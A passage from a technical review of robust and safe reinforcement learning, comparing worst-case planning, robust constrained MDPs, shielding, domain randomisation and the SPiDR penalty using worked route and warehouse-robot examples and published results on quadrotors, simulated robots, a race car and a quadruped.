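| Training method | Tracking error, nominal (cm) | Tracking error, shifted (cm) | Crashes, shifted |
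|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Randomised simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Worst fraction of simulators (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial forces (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The standard policy was the most accurate under nominal conditions and by far the worst after the shift. The tracking errors understate its disadvantage because they exclude flights that crashed. Robustness reduced nominal accuracy only slightly with RAPO, but RARL and EPOpt had nominal errors 12% and 21% larger than the standard policy's.

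Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 flights cannot produce rates of 12% and 16%, so the table may pool several training runs. If RAPO flew only 20 times, a crash-free record would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%, and its lead over randomised simulators in crash rate would be uncertain. Its lead in tracking error is clearer.

RAPO still worked when the payload and cable were shifted to twice the nominal maximum. The route policy planned for p up to 0.003 gained nothing at p = 0.02, because it could choose only between two routes. A flight controller, by contrast, can become slightly more cautious in response to slightly worse simulators, and that caution can carry over to conditions beyond them. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because the worst-case return covers only the dynamics in the set.

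Zouitine and colleagues instead looked for the worst case inside the set. They tested simulated robots on eleven tasks with different ranges of friction, mass and sometimes a third parameter, and evaluated each final policy on a grid of models across the whole range. The scores below are on a scale where 0 is a standard policy that trained on a single model, and the worst-case score of M2TD3 is 1 on every task. The scale for average scores also measures improvement over the standard policy. (The medians come from the published scores for each task.)

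| Training method | Worst case, mean of 11 tasks | Worst case, median | Average over the set, mean of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial forces (RARL) | 0.0 | −0.05 | −1.71 |
| Randomised simulators | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial parameters (M2TD3) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| IWOCS with grid search | 2.04 | 1.18 | 3.13 |

RARL's worst case was no better overall than that of a standard policy with no robust training, and it was better in only four of the eleven tasks. This may be because its adversary pushed the robots, while the tests changed their mass and friction. Similarly, Venkataraman and Seiler found that extra random disturbance did not protect Doyle's system against an error in the actuator's strength.

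IWOCS had the best worst case on seven tasks, but its hopper scores of 6.5 and 4.9 raised its mean considerably. The median of 1.18 better reflects its usual advantage over M2TD3. On the two tasks with a four-legged "ant", it scored below 0.3. Results also varied between runs of a version of IWOCS with a different search method. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the worst-case score rose by 21% to 32% in six of ten runs and did not improve in the other four.

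### Caution and the choice of set

Many researchers object that worst-case planning assumes an adversarial environment. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) consider it too pessimistic for this reason in *Robust Successor Features*, and optimise the average over the set instead. The two approaches can lead to different routes along the cliff. Suppose p is either 0.001 or, on a slippery floor, 0.02. The detour does better on average only if the chance of the slippery floor is above 17%. A worst-case planner takes the detour even if that chance is one in a million, and then loses an extra 3 points on nearly every crossing.

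A designer can also compromise by optimising the average over a fixed fraction of cases, such as the worst fifth, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the slippery floor has a 10% chance, the edge route loses 2.7 points on average over all cases, which is less than the detour's 4. Over the worst fifth of cases, half of which have the slippery floor, the edge route loses 9.6 on average, so a designer using CVaR would choose the detour. Both averages depend on how likely the slippery floor is, and a designer facing an unfamiliar site may have no good estimate of that, whereas worst-case planning needs only a list of possible conditions.

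Defenders of worst-case planning reply that much of the excess caution comes from badly chosen sets. The agent that took the detour because of one puddle was planning for nine others that did not exist, and a better set would have kept it on the edge. Scores on simulated robots partly support this reply, because planning for bad cases did not always lower the average. IWOCS had both the highest average over the set and the best worst case, although Zouitine and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to a fallback policy trained on randomised simulators. But M2TD3 had a lower average than the standard policy on three of the eleven tasks.

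An engineer can choose a better set by measuring how often the agent slips. If it takes n steps on the real floor without slipping, the engineer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. After 600 such steps, the set extends to 0.005 and the robust policy takes the detour, but after 1,000 it extends only to 0.003 and the policy takes the edge. Grand-Clément states the general guarantee that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its planned worst-case return or more.

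This guarantee holds only for the floor where the agent took those steps. If the floor was dry during the measurements and is wet at deployment, p may be 0.02, far outside either set. Collecting more data on the dry floor would shrink the set further and make walking along the edge look even safer. To protect against a deployment shift, the designer has to include values of p for wet floors, even though none of the data came from one.

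## Does a robust policy also keep its safety constraint?

Including wet floors in the uncertainty set protects a policy's reward on wet floors, but doesn't necessarily keep the policy within its safety limit. The planners in the previous section maximized worst-case reward. A policy can do that and still exceed a limit on falls. The reward may penalize falls too lightly to keep them under the limit, or the dynamics that lower the reward most may not be the ones that cause the most falls.

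In the route example, suppose the designer allows for any slip probability p up to 0.004. The edge route then loses at most 3.9 points on average, slightly less than the detour's 4, so the robust policy takes the edge on every trip. If the operator also wants at most 1% of trips to end in a fall, this policy's fall rate can be almost four times that limit.

The warehouse robot illustrates the other case. Suppose the floor is either rubber, which drains the battery but lets the robot brake at 2.4 metres per second squared, or polished concrete, which rolls freely but allows only 1.6. If the reward is speed minus energy use, rubber is the worst case for reward. A planner that checked only on rubber whether the robot stops before the dock edge would let it approach at 2.30 metres per second and brake at its usual point, 1.1 metres before the edge. On concrete, the robot would stop 55 centimetres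 past the edge. To be safe on both floors, it must approach at no more than 1.88 metres per second.

### A budget that holds for every model

A robust constrained MDP gives the reward and each cost their own worst case:

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

subject to max over P in U of C_k(π, P) ≤ V_k for every k

The robot's reward is then calculated as if the floor were rubber and its safety as if the floor were concrete, even though no single floor has both properties.

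In the route example with a 1% budget for falls, suppose the simulator has p = 0.002. The edge route then has a 1.98% risk of a fall, so the best permitted policy uses the whole budget by taking that route on about half of all trips, chosen at random.

| Planned for | Trips along the edge | Fall risk if p is 0.002 | Fall risk if p is 0.004 | Extra steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.002, no budget | 100% | 1.98% | 3.93% | 0 |
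| p = 0.002, budget of 1% | 50% | 1.00% | 1.98% | 2.0 |
| p up to 0.004, budget of 1% | 25% | 0.50% | 1.00% | 3.0 |

If p is actually 0.004, the policy planned for 0.002 falls in about 1.98% of trips, twice the budget. Planning for 0.004 halves the number of edge trips and adds about one step to the average trip. In the simulator, the robust policy uses only half its budget, leaving the other half as a margin.

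A designer could get the same policy by keeping p at 0.002 and cutting the budget to 0.5%. That shortcut works because only one number is uncertain. When many transitions are uncertain, the designer has to find the worst case before knowing how far to cut the budget.

### Where Lagrange multipliers go wrong

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to combine reward and cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

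L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − V)

An algorithm improves π for the current λ, then raises λ if the policy is over budget and lowers it if the policy is under. At p = 0.002, the edge route earns about 2 points more than the detour and adds 0.0198 to the fall risk, so the two routes tie at λ ≈ 102. The agent always takes the edge below that value and always takes the detour above it. To reach the 50% mix, the algorithm has to average the policies it produces along the way.

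This procedure finds the right answer for an ordinary constrained MDP because of strong duality, which means that choosing λ first and π second gives the same optimal value as the original problem. Strong duality holds because, under a single P, one policy can reproduce any mixture of two others. With an uncertainty set, each policy has its own worst P, and a policy that reproduces a mixture under one P may not do so under another. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a robust constrained problem in which the two optimal values differ, so even the best λ may lead to the wrong policy.

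An agent can avoid this problem by drawing one complete policy at random before each run, as the route agent does. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, mention an earlier method that relies on such draws. That method has to store a growing collection of policies and has no guarantee on how many updates it needs.

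Even with the right λ, training can get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models, one the worst case for the objective and the other the worst case for the constraint. Switching to a better action improves the objective in the first model and worsens the constraint by the same amount in the second. The two gradients cancel, so gradient descent stops. A small change to the example makes the stopping point a true local minimum. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor γ, there are problems where such a point is worse than the best policy by at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible cumulative cost, or about 17% at γ = 0.9.

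### One worst case or two

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar introduced robust constrained MDPs and a Lagrangian method for them in 2020. Their uncertainty set limits the total change in the probabilities of the next states. The algorithm sorts those states by value and moves as much probability as it can to the worst one. On the edge route, a limit of 0.004 lets it move 0.002 from the safe step to the fall, which raises p from 0.002 to 0.004.

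*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) notes that the method sorts by either reward or cost, so it protects only one of them. It would prepare the warehouse robot for rubber or concrete, but not both. If the algorithm misjudges which state is worst, it also makes transitions to that state too likely from every state at once. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) adds that the method updates the policy as if the worst model stayed the same, so an update may not improve the worst case.

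Bossens instead sorts by reward minus λ times cost, and replaces the sudden re-sorting with an adversary that starts at the nominal dynamics and gradually makes them harder. In inventory management and navigation tests with disturbed dynamics, combining both changes worked best overall. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) develops this into a method with convergence rates. The method uses mirror descent, which limits how far each update moves the policy from the last one, and applies it to the adversary as well.

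Both methods still use a single adversary for the weighted sum. If λ is small, that adversary may choose rubber, where the robot stops in time, and never test the robot on concrete. For any fixed λ, the shared adversary turns the task into an ordinary robust MDP, which is easier to solve than the problem with separate worst cases but may have a different solution.

Sun and colleagues' method, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), treats the worst case for the reward separately from the worst case for the constraint. Each update first estimates the model that is worst for the current policy's reward. An improvement step raises the reward under that model while keeping the new policy close to the old one. A projection step then adjusts the policy to meet the constraint under the model that is worst for the constraint. The method also works with continuous states. Its guarantee covers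 the reward and the constraint violation at each update, but not how close the final policy comes to the best one.

### The epigraph form and its erratum

The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues sets a target for the objective and treats it as one more constraint, instead of adding the two gradients. This rearrangement is called the epigraph form. For the route example with p up to 0.004, the algorithm would check whether any policy needs at most 2 extra steps per trip and falls on at most 1% of trips. No policy does, so it raises the target. A target of 3.5 steps is achievable, so it lowers the target again, and it keeps halving the interval until it reaches 2.98. To test each target, the algorithm repeatedly changes the policy to reduce whichever quantity exceeds its limit most.

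The paper claimed the first guarantee of a near-optimal policy for robust constrained MDPs, but an erratum withdraws that claim. The proof assumed that reducing the largest violation step by step always brings it to its minimum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not, even without a safety constraint.

Their counterexample has two models and can be pictured as two rooms with a gate between them. In model 1, action a₁ always leads to room 1 at no cost. Action a₂ keeps an agent in room 2 at no cost, but moves an agent from room 1 through the gate to room 2 at a cost of 1. Model 2 is the same with the rooms swapped. The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

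An agent that always chooses a₁ incurs a cost only if it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both models. An agent that always chooses a₂ also incurs a cost if it starts in the wrong room, which raises its expected cost to 0.505. If this second agent occasionally chooses a₁ in room 1, its cost falls slightly in model 1, but in model 2 that action takes it to room 2, where its usual action, a₂, leads through the gate. Every small change raises the worst-case cost, so gradient descent stays near a policy whose expected cost is five times that of the best one.

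Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. With a single budget and an (s, a)-rectangular set, robust value iteration on the cost can determine whether any policy is safe under every model. With many budgets, the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues proves that even this question is NP-hard, because each budget has its own worst model. Gradient methods succeed if every policy has a unique worst set of transition probabilities. A designer can sometimes ensure this by penalising the adversary for moving away from the nominal dynamics, but that changes the problem, since the policy then has less protection against models far from the nominal one.

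### A faster method and its assumptions

Ganguly and colleagues drop the search over targets. Their method, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises the larger of two quantities:

max{ J/λ, C − V }

Here J is the worst-case cost of the objective, such as extra steps, and C is the worst-case safety cost. If λ is large, J/λ is small, so a policy that is clearly over budget reduces C first.

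The two quantities are equal at the minimum, and since J/λ is positive, C is slightly over budget there. In the route example with p up to 0.004 and λ = 1,000, the policy takes the edge on 32% of trips and falls on 1.27%. Raising λ to 10,000 lowers the risk of a fall to 1.03%. To get below the limit, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the budget by ξ.

Their proof that the final policy meets the budget assumes that the best permitted policy leaves at least ξ of its budget unused. This assumption fails for the best route policy, which uses its whole budget, and it fails whenever the budget is an active constraint. Without it, they guarantee only that the violation is small, and the number of updates needed grows faster as the permitted violation shrinks.

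Another assumption limits how far the models may differ. For every transition, the proof requires γP ≤ βP̂ for some β below 1, where P is the model's probability and P̂ is the simulator's, so no model in the set can make a transition more than 1/γ times as likely as the simulator does. With γ = 0.99, that is an increase of about 1%, so the proof wouldn't cover a slip probability that doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. A further assumption requires one policy to be best from every starting state. The algorithm runs without these assumptions, and Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the limit on P in their experiments.

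| Method | Worst case it plans for | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Russel and colleagues' method (2020) | One model, worst for reward or for cost | None |
| RCPO (2024) | Separate models for reward and cost | Bounds on reward and violation at each update |
| Epigraph form (2024) | Separate models, working on the largest violation | Withdrawn |
| RNPG (2025) | Separate models, working on the larger of two terms | Within budget and within ε of the best policy after about 1/ε² updates, under strong assumptions |
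| Mirror descent (2025) | One model, worst for the weighted sum | Error shrinks as 1/T over T updates with exact values, or as 1/T^(1/3) with T samples |

### River swim

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with the epigraph method on several small problems. In one, a swimmer moves left or right between six islands. Only the two end islands give a reward, and the water becomes more dangerous towards the right. The swimmer has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cumulative danger below a limit. The researchers judged each policy by its worst case over all dynamics within a fixed Kullback–Leibler distance of the nominal ones.

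RNPG was the only method that found a policy within the limit. On a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG and the epigraph method both met the constraint, and RNPG earned more reward. Across four problems, RNPG took 49 to 177 seconds. The epigraph method took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long at γ = 0.9 and 2.8 to 6 times as long at γ = 0.995.

The epigraph method may have failed the river swim because it stopped too early, after only 100 policy updates for each of 10 targets. In its developers' experiments, it quickly found permitted policies on randomly generated problems with five constraints, while Lagrangian methods failed on some of them. All these tests used the same uncertainty set for training and evaluation, so they measure how well an algorithm solves its problem but not how a policy behaves under dynamics outside the set.

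Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, tested policies under disturbances at deployment. They added noise to the observations, changed the dynamics, and disturbed the actions with a push that began at step 20, lasted 80 steps and then faded by 10% per step. Their method estimates each state's value at several levels of random disturbance and gives more weight to the bad outcomes. Adding it to three existing safe-learning algorithms improved both safety and control on simulated carts, quadrotors and navigation tasks. They prove that the method is equivalent to solving a robust constrained MDP if its weights already cover the worst models for reward and for cost, which random disturbances in training may not ensure.

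### Robust shielding

A shield is a program that restricts which actions a policy may take during and after training. Most earlier shields required exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build one for an uncertainty set, which is a set of possible transition probabilities, in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

For each state, robust value iteration calculates the lowest limit on the probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee under every model. With p up to 0.004, this limit is 3.93% at the start of the edge route and zero on the detour. The agent begins with a violation budget, here 1%. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the limit calculated for that state, and an actual violation must be assigned 100%. The shield permits the action and its budgets only if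 the expected next budget, under the worst model, is no larger than the current one.

At the fork, the agent cannot simply choose the edge, because that would need a budget of 3.93%. It can choose the edge with a probability of 25% and assign the detour a budget of zero, for an average of 1%. In the first edge cell, the worst model gives a 0.4% chance of a fall. Otherwise the agent reaches the second cell, which needs 3.54%. The sum is again within its budget:

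0.004 × 100% + 0.996 × 3.54% = 3.93%

The shield thus allows the same share of edge trips as the robust constrained MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the shield keeps the violation probability within the limit for every model in the set. They also prove that, if the calculated probabilities are close to exact, an agent under the shield can still earn almost all the reward that a safe policy could. The agent maximises its reward in the environment where it trains, so only safety needs a worst case, and the conflict between two worst cases doesn't arise.

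The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer needs a finite model of everything that affects safety, although the rest of the environment can be infinite. At least one policy must meet the limit under every model in the set, and the set must contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these probabilities from samples, with a confidence interval for each. They also assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or at least how rare a possible transition can be, because samples alone cannot rule out an accident that has never happened.

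The shield becomes less cautious as the sample grows. After 10 steps without a slip, a 95% interval of the kind they use still allows p to be as high as 31%, so the shield permits the edge on only about 1% of trips. After 1,000 such steps, the upper limit falls to 0.37% and the shield permits the edge on 28% of trips. After 20,000, it permits the edge on every trip. A shield that used the observed frequency instead would set p to zero after the first 10 steps and always permit the edge. If p were actually 0.4%, the agent would then fall on 3.9% of trips.

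Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed the same pattern on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the safety threshold, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. Robust shields built from few samples lowered the reward, and on a slippery version of Pacman the researchers could not build one until they had more data. With more samples, rewards came close to those with a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a violation rate of 1%, so the assurance for limits that strict comes from the proof.

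Like the planner's guarantee in the previous section, this one holds only for the floor where the samples were collected. If p rises to 0.02 after 1,000 slip-free steps on a dry floor, the shield still permits the edge on 28% of trips, and the agent falls on about 5% of all trips, five times the budget. If p rises after 20,000 steps on the dry floor, the agent could take the edge on every trip and fall on 18% of them.

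## How much margin does training on randomised simulators create?

Robust planners and shields need a set of transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a racing car or a walking robot. Engineers usually train policies for such machines by domain randomisation, which means drawing a simulator's parameters at random many times and training one policy on all the resulting simulators. If the range of slip probabilities is wide enough, training covers wet floors even without data from one.

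The procedure has five steps:

1. List the uncertain parameters, such as mass, friction or motor strength, and choose a range or distribution for each.
2. At the start of each training run, draw a value for every parameter and set up the simulator with these values.
3. Run the current policy in that simulator without telling it the values.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward over many such runs.
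5. Install the final policy on the real machine with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like one more variation. They trained an object detector entirely on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. Random textures mainly protect against erratic behaviour, such as a robot swerving when low sun comes through the dock door. To get margin against a slippery floor, a designer has to randomise the physics too.

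*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, gives examples with robot hands, indoor drones and four-legged robots, and describes randomisation as a way to stop a policy from overfitting to one simulator. Some later versions change the randomisation ranges during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, mentions one approach that widens the ranges as the agent becomes more competent and another that adjusts them using runs on the real machine. Automatic widening reduces the designer's guesswork, but it sets the ranges by what the policy can handle in simulation, which has little to do with deployment conditions such as how wet the floor will be.

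### Averages and rare conditions

Step 4 maximises

average over ξ of R(π, P_ξ)

where ξ stands for the drawn parameters and P_ξ for the dynamics they produce. This is still a common objective. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to train a vibration controller.

Training for the best average result may add no margin against a rare condition. In the route example, suppose again that 10% of the simulators have a slippery floor, with a slip probability p of 0.02, and the other 90% have p = 0.001. The edge route still loses less on average than the detour (2.7 points against 4), so training selects the edge route. It would produce the same policy if no simulator had a slippery floor.

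A designer can give the slippery floors more weight by optimising CVaR, the average over the worst cases. In the worst 10% of simulators, the edge route loses 18.3 points, so the policy takes the detour. The detour is better for any worst-case fraction up to about 57%.

The margin depends on whether the algorithm learns from the worst simulators or the worst runs. It could run the policy many times in each of 100 simulators and learn only from the 10 with the lowest average reward. If it instead learns from the worst 10% of individual runs, it also reacts to bad luck. At p = 0.001, about 1% of trips along the edge end in a fall, so the worst tenth of trips lose 10 points on average. The policy then takes the detour even if every simulator has a dry floor.

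Giving bad cases extra weight does not always help in practice. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, training on the worst fraction of simulators led to slightly more crashes after the shift than plain randomisation did. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) reports a clearer example, using a controller that pushes a block in simulation. The controller generates candidate actions, tries each in several randomised simulators and carries out the one with the best rating. Rating candidates by their worst result generally performed worst, and adding simulators worsened its performance further. Rating them by their average result performed in between, and rating them by their best result performed best or nearly best.

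The paper's hypothesis is that randomisation also affects which local optimum the search settles in. If a push succeeds in only one simulator, it gets no credit under a pessimistic rating, and the controller may never try it. The costs in this test came from the pushing task, so the test provides little evidence about whether an optimistic controller would respect a safety limit.

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Queeney and Benosman start from a distribution over transition models. When estimating future reward and cost, they give extra weight to the models that lead to higher costs or lower rewards. They prove that this method, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution over models in a certain set. This is less severe than planning for the single worst model, because the worst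 distribution can still include good models. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a method that plans for the worst model. RAMU earned slightly more reward but met its safety constraint in 80% of the test environments, compared with 87% for the worst-case method.

### How the range sets the margin

The parking robot can choose any distance from the dock edge, so even a plain average changes its behaviour. Suppose its simulators place the edge at random around the expected position, with a Gaussian spread, and the robot can't sense where the edge is. The spread then acts like additional stopping error, and the earlier formula gives the best margin:

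| Spread of edge positions in training (cm) | Best margin (cm) | Failure rate if the real edge is 2 cm closer | Points lost per stop if the real edge has not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 | 7.2% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 3.3% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.20 | almost 0 | 7.2 |

The first half-centimetre of spread more than halves the failure rate after the shift and loses only 0.2 points per stop. Increasing the spread from 1 to 2 centimetres loses another 2.4 points, but the risk it removes was already small.

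The margin also depends on how the objective weights the simulators. If 90% of the simulators have the edge in its usual place and 10% have it 1 centimetre closer, optimising the average produces a margin of 3.82 centimetres, about a third of a centimetre more than without randomisation. Optimising CVaR over the worst 10% of simulators produces 4.46 centimetres, the same as planning for the closer edge alone. When the edge is 1 centimetre closer, the policy trained on the average fails on 0.24% of stops and the CVaR policy fails on 0.027%.

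With only two routes to choose from, widening the range of p has no effect until it changes the choice of route. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and some upper limit, a policy trained on the average keeps to the edge until the limit passes 0.0082, while a worst-case planner switches to the detour when the limit passes 0.0041.

Ranges can also be too wide. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that broad randomisation may include scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training noisier and can degrade the policy. CVaR is especially vulnerable to this problem. If 10% of the simulators start the robot so close to the edge that it always falls, they make up the entire worst 10%, and the policy learns nothing from the rest. There is no general rule for choosing the ranges, and the paper calls the choice problem-dependent.

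### Memory and real data

Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters, one of which is the real world, though nobody knows which one. They measure the sim-to-real gap as the difference between the real-world value of the randomised policy and that of the best possible policy. They prove bounds on this gap and show that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without real data.

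Memory also matters in their theory, because a policy that remembers what has happened can work out which simulator it is in. Suppose the route agent walks 100 steps on the same floor, at a safe distance from the cliff, before it reaches the fork. The probability that it slips at least once is 87% if p is 0.02 and 10% if p is 0.001. If it takes the detour after any slip and the edge otherwise, its average loss over the 90/10 mix is 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for always taking the edge and 4 for always taking the detour. On slippery floors, its average loss is 5.9 points, compared with 18.3 for always taking the edge. The agent can therefore keep a wide margin only where it seems to need one, though it still walks along the edge on 13% of the slippery floors.

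The bound weakens as the number of candidate simulators, N, grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that the bound for uniform randomisation scales with N³ log N, so doubling N raises it more than eightfold. The same paper studies an alternative that fits the distribution of simulators to recorded data from the real system before training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a proof that this approach is statistically consistent, meaning that the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as the data accumulate.

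Fitting the simulator's randomisation to data makes the policy better suited to the conditions in that data, but it can remove the margin against other conditions, just as an uncertainty set estimated on a dry floor may leave no margin for a wet one.

### SPiDR's counterexample

A designer can add a safety budget to domain randomisation by maximising average reward over the simulators while keeping average cost within the budget. Yarden As and colleagues, who developed the SPiDR method, show that the resulting policy can exceed the budget on a real system arbitrarily close to every simulator.

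In the example, an agent makes a single choice and then stays in one of two states forever. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step. State 2 gives neither.

| Action | Chance of state 1 in every simulator | Chance of state 1 in reality |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| a₂ | ½ | ½ + ε |

The budget equals the expected cost of a₁ in the simulators. The trained policy always chooses a₁, because that earns the most reward and just meets the budget. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 50.5 and the real cost is 51.5. The only safe policy is to choose a₂ every time.

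The simulators in the example are identical, so they all share the same small error, and the policy uses its whole budget, leaving no margin to absorb that error. The average objective doesn't cause this problem, because CVaR or any other way of weighting the simulators would produce the same policy.

### A penalty on disagreement

As and colleagues start from a version of the simulation lemma:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

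The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the simulators and the states the policy visits in them. L is an upper bound on how quickly the expected future cost can change with the state. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 per centimetre and the mismatch averages 0.05 centimetres, the real cost can be up to 4.95 higher than the simulated one. A policy is therefore safe if its simulated cost is at least 4.95 below the budget.

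SPiDR makes the policy reserve this amount by adding it to the cost at every step. Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real system, so the method substitutes the disagreement among simulators:

training cost = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a)

Here v is the variance of the next state across simulators, summed over the components of the state, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. (It isn't a Lagrange multiplier.)

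The method adds one step to ordinary domain randomisation. After each action, the computer also simulates that action from the same state in n other randomly drawn simulators, calculates v and adds λv to the recorded cost. Any algorithm for constrained MDPs can then train the policy. In tests on three simulated robots, the costs stayed within budget with n = 8 or more, and using up to 32 extra simulators slowed training only slightly.

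The warehouse robot shows how the penalty creates margin. Suppose its simulators differ only in brake strength. While the robot rolls freely, they all predict the same next state and the penalty is zero. When it brakes, the predicted speeds spread in proportion to the commanded force, so their variance, and with it the penalty, grows with the square of the force. Braking half as hard cuts the penalty per step to a quarter but takes twice as long, so the total penalty halves. The policy therefore learns to brake early and gently, which leaves stronger braking in reserve if the robot slows less than expected.

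As and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated v for a simulated pole on a cart. The disagreement generally grew with the size of the action and was greatest near the upright position, where a small push in either direction can make the pole fall.

### What the theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a large enough penalty meets its budget on the real system. The penalty is large enough if, for every state and action, it is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest mismatch between any simulator and reality. At least one policy must also be able to meet the budget with the penalty included.

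The proof needs L to be finite, which can fail at a sharp failure boundary. If a robot stops without any error, moving it 1 millimetre past the dock edge makes its expected cost jump, and no finite L applies. Noise smooths out this jump. With a stopping error of 1 centimetre, the probability of a fall changes by at most 0.4 per centimetre. With an error of 0.1 centimetres, it changes by at most 4 per centimetre, so a more precise robot needs a larger penalty for the same mismatch.

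A second theorem connects the mismatch to v. It assumes that the set of possible states is bounded, that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount, and that both the real dynamics and each simulator lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the mixture of all simulators. Then, with high probability,

largest mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves C₂ε, which As and colleagues call irreducible. A designer can cover it by choosing a larger λ, since v never falls below its minimum. But calculating how large λ must be requires knowing ε, which depends on the real system. If the real machine can do something that no simulator can, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The constants also grow with the number of states, so the proof does not strictly apply to a robot whose position can take any value.

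In their conference presentation, As and colleagues call disagreement among simulators "a good heuristic", which is more accurate than calling it a guarantee. The guarantee holds if the penalty exceeds the mismatch, and whether λv does so on a given robot is an empirical question.

### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. Each collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at speed counted for more than a light touch. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range, because excessive joint motion can make the legs collide. The researchers used five random seeds per method and ran each policy five times on the car and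 ten times on the quadruped.

Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation on both tasks but exceeded it on both real machines. Their cost on the real machines was 6.2 times SPiDR's for the car and 26.1 times for the quadruped. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both, so the cost under plain randomisation was at most these multiples of the budget.

The extra margin did not reduce the reward much. On the car, SPiDR achieved a higher reward than plain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. When As and colleagues repeated the quadruped test with a different learning algorithm, plain randomisation again met the constraint only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot.

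RAMU followed the commands in 12% of its trials on the quadruped and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This comparison is weak evidence about risk measures, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomisation was the main reason for the falls, and they suggest combining the two methods. Even if SPiDR's 50 trials were fully independent, they would be compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 6%.

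Reducing the training budget is a simpler way to add margin, but it did not add enough on the car. Budgets of 7.5 and zero lowered the real cost without bringing it within the limit, and with a budget of zero the algorithm did not converge to a policy that met the constraint. A smaller budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is concentrated in the states where the simulators' predictions differ.

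Wider ranges also failed in a test that As and colleagues ran entirely in simulation. The training model of the car ignored the interaction between tyres and ground, while the test model included tyre forces and a detailed motor. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, four times the original width, and plain randomisation exceeded the budget at every width. Varying the throttle only makes the training car faster or slower, and it cannot skid at any setting.

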